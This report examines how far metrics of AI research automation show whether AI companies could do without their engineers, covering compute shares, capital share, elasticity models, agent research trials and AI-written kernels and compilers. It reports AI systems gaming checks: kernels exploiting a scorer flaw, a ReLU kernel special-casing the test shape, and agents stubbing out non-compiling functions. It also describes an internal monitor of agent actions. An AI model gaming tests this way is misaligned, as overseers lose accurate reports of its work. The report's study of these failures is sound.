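The distribution of computing power is how a company divides its chips' time among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers, and AI agents that work inside the company. If internal agents take a growing share, AI is probably doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customers' use, so that company growth isn't mistaken for automation.

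Companies can easily collect these figures because they already track their chips closely, but they rarely publish them. Anthropic published related figures in September. From July 13 to 20, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because it left out work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic's figures divide computing power by purpose, so they do not show how much of it does work that people once did.

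Other events can also shift the distribution. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted its use to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analyzed, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. An outsider would have seen almost no change in the totals, but might have concluded from the Astra figures alone that research had collapsed.

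Capital share is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending:

capital share = computing costs ÷ (labor + computing + other costs) × 100

Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing, $1 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 80%. If it then doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 89%, although AI has not replaced any engineers. Chan and colleagues mention this weakness, along with distortions from waste and changes in chip prices.

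The formula also counts some human labor as capital, which makes research look more automated than it is. A research company records its whole computing bill as capital, but part of that money pays the wages of people who work for cloud providers, utilities and chip suppliers, such as the electricians who keep the data center running. If $2 billion of the $8 billion in the example ended up as wages at these companies, the true capital share would be 60%, not 80%.

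In a footnote, Chan and colleagues mention a variant that would correct for this, the network-adjusted capital share, which they credit to Trammell. It measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labor anywhere in its supply chain, and it is the only measure in their paper that covers power stations, fabs and mines. Calculating it would require wage data from many companies in many countries, which the research company doesn't have. Because it counts wages, it could also understate dependence on low-paid workers who are hard to replace.

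Permission lists set out what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. Chan and colleagues suggest including actions such as changing code already in use, starting a training run, releasing a model and accessing sensitive data. A complete list would show every point where the company requires human approval before work can continue. This may be more useful than a percentage for identifying which people could block an order.

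But the company can change the list at will, and the list can't show whether the AI would do the job well without approval. It also can't show whether approval means anything in practice, since a person who approves hundreds of requests a day may not read them. Software can also do the checking. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, blocking about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

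### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Three companies have thresholds for automating AI research, which Chan and colleagues summarize as they stood in March 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases its threshold on speed, specifically compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In the AI self-improvement category of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

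By early October 2026, none of the three companies appeared to have announced that a model had reached its threshold for research automation. OpenAI's research intern sounds close to the assistant described in the company's own threshold definition, but OpenAI did not say in its September post whether any model had reached High for self-improvement.

Each company judges its own models, sometimes on weak evidence. Anthropic has asked staff whether its Opus 4.5 model could completely replace a junior machine learning researcher. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research, cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating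 it. The review covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

These thresholds concern how fast AI research moves, so a company could cross one with its whole staff still at work. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but it does not add a test of dependence either.

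### The measures side by side

The table shows which layers of the AI stack these measures cover. "Lower layers" means data centers, power, chip design, fabrication, and equipment and materials.

| Metric | Latest value | Layers covered | Layers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic (June 2026); 50% of new code at Google (early 2026) | Model research; training and serving software; scripts for clusters | Code review, hands-on cluster operation, lower layers |
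| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Software tasks like those in model research and training software | Cluster operation, lower layers |
| Anthropic's index | 26% at AL4, over 90% at AL3 or above, none at AL5 (August 2026) | Model research; training software; probably some cluster operation | Suppliers' staff and lower layers |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August 2026) | Research organization, including some infrastructure builders | Cluster staff elsewhere, lower layers |
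| OpenAI's intervention rate | People stepped in at least once in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Tasks that researchers give to agents | Work that nobody gives to agents, lower layers |
| Researcher headcount | Proposed by Chan and colleagues; no standard figure | Model research | Operational staff, lower layers |
| Distribution of computing power | Partial: 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety (July 2026) | Use of chips for research, training and service | The people at every layer |
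| Capital share | Proposed; no standard figure | Research staff, as labor | Lower layers, whose wages count as capital |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Proposed; no standard figure | All layers, through their wages | None in principle |
| AI permission lists | Proposed; no standard figure | Approvals inside the AI company | Suppliers' staff and lower layers |
| Safety framework thresholds | No company appears to have announced reaching one | Speed of model research | Cluster operation as such, lower layers |

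## Whether those metrics show that engineers are no longer needed

No published metric shows that an AI company could do without its engineers. The metrics measure the total work that AI does, and a company with a given total can depend heavily on people or hardly at all. There is still a serious argument for using them as a guide.

### Why research metrics might track dependence

The people who build models are probably the hardest in the AI stack to replace. Many firms employ electricians, so a ruler whose electricians refuse to cooperate can look for others, but few people have trained a frontier model. OpenAI's staff prevailed in 2023 partly because they were so hard to replace. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* describes software engineering as a large part of AI research, so a metric that tracks code covers much of these people's work.

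Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that once AI research reached parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The AI they produced would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, including how to control robots, mine ore or manufacture semiconductors. If she is right, progress in automating research is an early sign that every other layer of the stack will be automated too.

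This is plausible, but it assumes that AI has already taken over research, so the metrics would have to show when that has happened. It also leaves a period of unknown length in which AI can do research but can't yet maintain a power plant, so a walkout by the plant's workers would still be effective.

### Why a share of the work doesn't show who can leave

Suppose AI research consists of 100 equally important tasks. AI does 95 of them as well as people do, and without help it does the other five a tenth as well. A company could fairly say that AI does 95% of the work. If all its researchers and engineers left, its remaining output would depend on how far good work on some tasks can make up for bad work on others.

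If better performance on some tasks can fully make up for worse performance on others, output is the simple average, 95.5%, but if the weakest task limits the total, as on an assembly line, output is 10%.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which runs from zero (the assembly line) to infinity (the orchards). For this example the formula is:

output = (0.95 × 1^ρ + 0.05 × 0.1^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

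In words, raise the quality of each task to the power ρ, take the average, and then undo the power. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a low quality turns into a large number and pulls the result down by more than its 5% weight suggests. An elasticity of one half makes ρ equal to −1, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as strong complementarity between technology and human skill. The formula then becomes the harmonic mean:

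output = 1 ÷ (0.95/1 + 0.05/0.1) = 1 ÷ 1.45 = 69%

Average speed works the same way. A driver who covers 95 kilometers at 100 km/h and five kilometers at 10 km/h takes 1.45 hours and averages 69 km/h. The slow five kilometers take up about a third of the travel time.

| Elasticity σ | Output without people, AI at a tenth of the human standard on five tasks | Output without people, AI unable to do those five tasks |
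|---|---|---|
| Infinite (free substitution) | 95.5% | 95% |
| 0.83 | 87% | 0% |
| 0.61 | 78% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0% |
| 0 (weakest task sets the pace) | 10% | 0% |

Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same formula to research tasks with a baseline of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, and a range from 0 to 0.83. Other growth models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how well machines replace labor in the whole economy, not on data about research. The elasticity accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's own question, whether AI progress could feed on itself. It matters far more for predicting what happens after a walkout, since his range alone moves the result in the example from 10% to 87%.

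The result also depends on how well AI does the five tasks. If it reached nine tenths of the human standard on them, at least 90% of output would remain at any elasticity. If it could not do them at all, output would be zero at any elasticity of one or below. The company's 95% figure would be true in both cases. This may be partly why CSET doubts that new data on automation will settle disputes among experts, who start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

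Anthropic's index comes closest to giving outsiders what they would need, because the company rated hundreds of categories of work. But Tadepalli points out that the company published only the aggregate shares, not the task list or the individual ratings, so nobody outside can look for the five weak tasks. Anthropic also weighted each category by the staff time spent on it, so a task that takes 1% of staff time adds 1% to the index even if all the other work has to wait for it.

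A company might try to make up for weak work by running more copies of the AI. Tadepalli assumes this works within a single task, so ten times the computing power would make up for work of one-tenth the quality. He rejects the same assumption for research as a whole because it would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Whether the ruler's AI can get by without the departed staff therefore depends on whether it does the remaining tasks slowly or can't do them properly at all.

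### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data have drifted beyond what a model can handle. The agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then graded its results as if reviewing them for the conference.

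The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on rented chips, a computer of their own and access to the web. They did all the engineering the research required, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and complete, formatted papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the fault and fixed it. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

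The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers, which the agents had to consult, found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never started again with a new approach.

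Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, so they did not fail for lack of computing power. More copies of the same agent would probably have produced more papers with the same weaknesses. On this evidence, good engineering did not make up for poor judgment, which suggests that a weakness in one part of research can limit the whole.

A second run on the data-drift question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex software, gave similar results. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

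Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some members of the core team have said publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them. The engineering result is harder to attribute to bias, because most of the collaborators had predicted otherwise.

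If a company lost its engineers but kept its researchers, agents like these could probably do much of the routine work of writing code and running experiments. Without the researchers, the experiments would continue but nobody would choose them well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that AI often completes very large software tasks when the result is easy and cheap to check and the task needs little new thinking. Much of an engineer's work meets those conditions, since running a program shows whether it crashes.

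Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Some of it is raising a score on a fixed metric, and agents have already beaten human experts in several such contests, including training a small language model as fast as possible. A ruler might be content with that kind of progress, in which case the researchers who walked out would have less leverage than the two rejections suggest.

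The experiment also gives only limited evidence that agents can replace engineers. The agents worked on a few rented machines that other people maintained, which is a much smaller job than keeping a cluster of many thousands of chips healthy. A conflict between Claude and OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, kept crashing the session. The agents could not repair it, so a person had to write a fix, which restarted the agent 14 times in one run and five in the other. Writing the fix took a small share of the total hours, but the agents could not have continued without it. Kirgis and colleagues expect a model vendor's own software to be more reliable, and if one company owned both the model and the software, its engineers would presumably have fixed the bug earlier.

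### The people who keep the chips running

All 100 tasks in the earlier example are research tasks, and the published metrics are limited in much the same way. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the technicians, plant operators and cluster engineers who keep existing chips available. He holds computing power constant, which is sensible for his purpose because new chips would arrive too slowly to matter, but that assumption is valid only while those people keep working.

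His equations can still give an idea of how much depends on them. A company might have 1,000 researchers, AI that can do 95% of research tasks, and enough chips for that AI to supply the labor of 100,000 researchers. With an elasticity of one half, the company's research output equals that of about 86,800 researchers working without AI. If the chips stop, it falls back to 1,000, a loss of almost 99%. The true loss would be larger, because experiments also need computing power, which the model leaves out.

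So the technicians who could stop the chips hold about as much power over this company's research as its entire research staff does. A high score for research automation means they have more power, because more of the output depends on the machines they maintain. How quickly a walkout would stop the chips is a separate question.

### A few loyal supervisors may be enough

The metrics can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a ruler still needs the whole staff when a small part of it would do. In the same imaginary company, most of the researchers can leave before output drops to what people could manage without AI:

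| Researchers who stay | Output, in researchers working without AI | Share of the original output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86,800 | 100% |
| 100 | 29,400 | 34% |
| 10 | 3,900 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The people who stay concentrate on the 5% of tasks that AI can't do, and AI does everything else. A hundred loyal researchers would produce 29 times as much as the full staff of 1,000 could without AI. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that any researcher can do any of the human tasks. A real group of a hundred might include nobody who understands the training data, for example, but a ruler with time to prepare could choose the hundred to avoid such gaps.

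According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic believes it is on the path to one of its scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them.

AL4, the level on Anthropic's scale at which AI does most of a task and a person supervises, is more important than it looks. A company whose work was nearly all at AL4 would still score zero at AL5, the level of full autonomy. An observer waiting for AL5 to rise would conclude that the company still needed people, but it might need only the supervisors. Most of the staff would have lost their leverage long before AL5 rose. Anthropic was some way from that point in August 2026, with only about a quarter of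 its work at AL4.

Supervisors at AL4 do not necessarily need much expertise either. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that someone can supervise and approve the AI's work without understanding it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A ruler who needs only approval can get it from anyone loyal, but noticing that a training run is going wrong still takes an expert. OpenAI's finding that people stepped in during over half of the longer successful tasks suggests that correction remained common in mid-2026.

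Skills may also fade among the engineers who remain. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help had a weaker understanding of it and were worse at debugging. Engineers who understand their own code less well have less expertise to withhold from a ruler, but they are also less useful to that ruler when the AI fails, so the loss of skill does not clearly favor either side.

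Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help, and that work on it stop if they can't. They intend this as a safety measure, but it would also preserve a group of people who understand the system well enough for their refusal to matter, as long as the company's leaders let the audits continue.

### Definitions built on removal

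Some researchers define automation directly by what would happen if people left. Cotra's definition, the strictest in common use, requires that a company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. When she published it in early 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would meet it by the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different comparison. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This amounts to Cotra's parity milestone for a single profession, so a company could reach it and still lose much of its software output if the engineers left.

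The automated coder can also come too late as a warning, because it requires the company to do without every engineer. The imaginary company above would fail a similar test for its researchers, since its output is zero with no people and 1,000 with no AI. But with ten researchers and the AI it would produce 3,900, so it would rather lay off the other 990 than give up the AI. Cotra's definition has the same weakness, since a company could fail to meet it for years while depending on fewer and fewer people.

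By contrast, *A breakdown of AI capability levels*, a LessWrong forum post mirrored on GreaterWrong, measures how much AI speeds up research labor. It rates AI by how much faster a company's employees would have to work to match its usefulness. This is a good way to forecast progress, but it assumes the employees are there, and AI that makes a staff five times as productive could still be useless without them.

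No company will test these definitions on its own staff, so forecasters have to infer from other metrics whether AI is close to meeting them. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's time horizon, and has to estimate what horizon an automated coder would need at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years until early 2026, when he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Partly for this reason, he moved his forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, while his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These are informed judgments, but nobody has measured how the length of tasks AI can complete relates to whether it can do without engineers.

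In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that at her milestone, human researchers would give broad goals to teams of thousands of AI agents, which would run the experiments by themselves. Each goal would be work that would take several people several years. People would still choose the goals, but in a company controlled by a ruler, those people could be the ruler and a few trusted advisers.

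## AI that optimizes kernels, compilers and cluster scheduling

Kernels, compilers and cluster schedulers are the software between a model and the chips that run it. Few engineers write them well. AI companies have reported some of their most striking gains from automating this work. A computer can time a program and check its output against the correct answer, so an AI can try thousands of versions without anyone reading them.

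### What this software does and who writes it

A chip such as an Nvidia GPU contains thousands of small processing units, which a model uses for a few kinds of operation, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel is the program that performs one such operation on the chip. It divides the numbers among the processing units and controls which of them stay in the chip's small, fast memory. Two kernels can compute the same result at very different speeds.

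Most researchers never write a kernel. They write in PyTorch, a programming framework that calls ready-made kernels, many of them from Nvidia's library. Specialists at chipmakers and large AI companies write these kernels. The work takes a lot of time and expertise (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, *KernelBench*, 2025). At Meta, one kernel for one type of chip used to take an expert two to eight weeks, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the company's engineers.

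A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor and optimizes them for speed. An error in a compiler can cause errors in every program it translates. A cluster scheduler assigns jobs to machines and sets when they run. Poor scheduling leaves processors idle on machines whose memory is full. Infrastructure engineers at companies with large data centers write and tune the schedulers.

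This software doesn't wear out, so if every kernel engineer at a company walked out tonight, its kernels would run the same tomorrow. The company would need those engineers when it bought a new type of chip, changed the design of its models or discovered a security hole. AI that can handle those events therefore reduces the engineers' leverage more than AI that makes an existing kernel 20% faster.

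### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by trial and error. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system in May 2025, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure, using it on encryption code for Google's own AI chips:

1. A programmer supplies written instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
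2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for Google's Gemini models.
3. The models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores each new version. For a kernel, the score might be the running time, and any version that gives wrong answers drops out.
5. The best correct versions join the database, and the cycle starts again.

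The system also keeps some programs that differ from the best ones in length or complexity, because keeping only the best can leave the search stuck on small variations of one idea. The search will still make progress if nearly all of the models' proposals are wrong, as long as the evaluator scores them correctly.

Google reported three results from AlphaEvolve. It found a new rule for Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and Google had been using it for more than a year when it announced the result. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Finally, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for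 the step in which a model relates each word to the others, by up to 32.5%. It did this by changing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler.

Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Google reported these figures itself, but it had good reason to get the scheduler figure right because it plans machine purchases around how full its existing machines are.

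A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days it had found better rules for choosing which data to drop from a computer's fast memory, which used to take people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to disk each time it stores something, and its compiler suggestions reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. Google also uses it regularly in chip design. The payment company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google Cloud offered the system to selected customers in December 2025 and put it on general sale in July 2026, according to an update to the original announcement (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

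People still have to supply the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on using AlphaEvolve in mathematics, confirms that the user typically does this. It can take a long time. The subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) worked on their goals for many months, because they noticed some constraints only after the system had produced a high-scoring answer that was useless to them. Google's engineers also still have to put the improved code into the company's software. Google considered it an advantage that its engineers could read and debug the new Borg rule.

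### Kernels written by language models

The standard test for AI-written kernels is KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues published in February 2025. In each of its 250 PyTorch tasks, the AI has to write a kernel that gives the same result as PyTorch in less time. The score is the share of kernels that are correct and faster than PyTorch by a chosen factor.

In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system named after Nvidia's programming platform. The company claimed speed-ups of up to 381 times on one operation and 147 times on another, with a median of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm the figures. By February 24, Sakana had admitted that its AI was exploiting a memory flaw in the scoring program that let some kernels avoid having their answers checked, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI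 CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Sakana's search in effect rewarded anything that scored well, and cheating kernels scored better than good ones. Its follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reported that kernels could also cheat KernelBench's own checks and show fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana built a stricter benchmark in response. Other researchers later had to clean up the archive of about 30,000 kernels that Sakana released. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), they started with the fastest kernel for each of 59 tasks, rejected it if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest until one passed.

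Better models still have this problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench draws its test numbers from between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This passed as a correct kernel 374 times faster than PyTorch, but it would give wrong answers in any model that feeds it negative numbers.

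Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers. They also corrected the comparison with PyTorch. Recent Nvidia chips have special units for matrix multiplication, and PyTorch uses them fully only if the programmer changes one setting. KernelBench had left the setting off, so an AI could look brilliant by turning it on. With both corrections, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. It was still the best of the seven models tested:

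| Type of task | Correct kernel | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 99% of tasks | 52% of tasks | 0.90 |
| Several operations in a chain | 99% | 65% | 0.85 |
| A whole model | 96% | 32% | 0.92 |

The best models can now easily write working kernels, but have difficulty outperforming libraries written by specialists. About 28% of GPT-5.5's kernels also needed more memory than PyTorch did, which can make a kernel useless if the chip's memory is nearly full.

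The average understates what a company could get from AI, though. The company can time both kernels and keep the faster one, so an AI that writes the faster kernel for half of the tasks is already useful. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model a single prompt, took the best of five attempts and did not let it measure and improve its kernels. Agents that can run their own code would probably do better, and so might models released since the tests in May 2026.

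Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show. Meta runs more than 1,500 of these models on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own chips, and it needs thousands of kernels for each platform. An engineer describes the kernel, and language models write candidates. The system tests and times the candidates, then uses the results to decide which to develop further. It looks up details of a chip in a store of notes about each type of hardware.

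KernelEvolve solved all 250 KernelBench tasks and produced correct kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. Meta reports that the work takes hours instead of weeks, and that the new kernels ran up to 17 times faster than PyTorch's in production. A gain that large can simply mean that nobody had tuned the PyTorch version for that chip. But Meta uses these kernels in its advertising business, where one that skipped the calculation, as GPT-5.5's ReLU did, would probably be caught quickly.

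### Anthropic's training-code task

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

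The human baseline is one working day, and a person given a month would presumably get well beyond four times. Still, a rise from 3 to 52 times in eleven months on the same task is hard to explain unless the models improved greatly.

Similar gains are unlikely on the code that trains Claude. A program that a person can make four times faster in a day had a lot of waste in it. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains commercial models, and the improvement AlphaEvolve found in such code shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Anthropic's people also chose the task, wrote the starting code and set the checks in advance.

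### A C compiler from sixteen agents

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C, from scratch and without internet access. By his account, the project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 at Anthropic's prices, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the video game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

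Carlini left the programming to the agents. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file, did it, merged the result with the other agents' work and took another task. He spent most of his effort on the tests. He looked for good test suites, watched for Claude's mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up an automatic check that blocked such changes.

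The agents got stuck when their compiler had to build Linux. They could divide up the hundreds of separate failures in a test suite, but Linux is a single build, so all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini got around this by having GCC, a long-established free compiler, compile most of Linux and giving the new compiler only a random selection of the files. If the result failed, the fault had to be in how the new compiler handled those files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

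Programs built with the compiler run more slowly than programs GCC builds with every optimization turned off. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. One piece of code that PCs need to start Linux must fit in 32 kilobytes, but Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler uses GCC for this part too. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

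Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), Lattner thinks AI has automated implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important. C compilers are also unusually well documented, and a new one can copy GCC's behavior, whereas a compiler for a new AI chip has no equivalent to be compared with.

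### Where the scores come from

In all these projects, people chose the target and supplied the means of scoring it. Even when the score was simple, such as a kernel's running time, the checks around it were not. Specialists at Sakana and on the KernelBench team wrote checks that a model got past. Evaluation is therefore skilled work, and a ruler who relied on an AI to speed up his kernels would need someone able to tell whether a 374-fold speed-up was real.

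A high score also may not carry over to the real problem. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had again chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

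On the other hand, evaluators stay with a company when the engineers who wrote them leave. An AI can use the tests those engineers wrote over the years to continue some of their work, so the harm from a walkout may depend on how much of the software already has good tests. Redwood Research's finding that AI does best on large tasks that are easy to check is consistent with this. Programs with existing users often have such checks already.

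### The port of Bun

People long expected AI to have difficulty moving a large program from one programming language to another, because the task has no natural score and a mistake in any of a million lines can matter. The best-documented attempt is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner started Bun in 2021, and Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code depends on it, bought it in December 2025. Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, is an interested party's account, since he works for Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model, but he does list what went wrong.

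Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and many of Bun's crashes came from memory mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Sumner thought that porting Bun to Rust would take three engineers who knew the program well about a year, and that the team could not have stopped other work for that long. One engineer completed the port in 11 days in May 2026, with model use worth about $165,000.

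He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the guide on three files before using it on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others, which saw only the changes, looking for errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days. The translated code did not work yet, and it took many more rounds to fix some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

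Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and several times the agents would have made no progress without him. Within two minutes of starting, they were undoing each other's work with commands meant for a single programmer. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that would not compile with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions rather than the code. Before merging more than a million new lines, he checked that the tests were really running and tried the program himself.

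Unlike most programs, Bun had a test suite of more than a million checks written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both the old version and the new one. All of them passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor before the merge, and Sumner didn't skip or delete any. The new version fixes 128 bugs, runs 2% to 5% faster and uses far less memory in some jobs. Claude Code has run on it since June. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

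The tests still missed 19 faults, a small number for a program of this size. Users and engineers found them afterwards, and the team fixed them. In one, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had a much larger number, which reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit. In another, a command worked in Zig but was missing from the finished program in Rust, because the two languages treat nearly identical lines differently.

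Only one engineer had to agree to this port, which might otherwise have taken three engineers a year. He was unusually well suited to it because he had written most of the first version and had done a smaller port between languages before. Anthropic reports that in a single month its individual developers ported ten packages, ranging from tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. This suggests that developers other than a program's creator can do the job, though they probably need to be able to tell when the agents are cheating.

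### Migrations, security fixes and new hardware

Most programs don't have a test suite like Bun's. Anthropic's guide to such migrations says a strong automatic judge is a prerequisite, and suggests testing the judge by running it on the original program, which should pass, and on a deliberately broken copy, which should fail. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no suitable suite when he moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, so he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed further tests and ran them for four nights, fixing what broke.

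AI can build part of its own evaluator when there is an old program to copy, because the old program's behavior defines the correct answer. If an engineer wants the new version to behave differently, or the old one has errors nobody has documented, a person has to decide what counts as correct.

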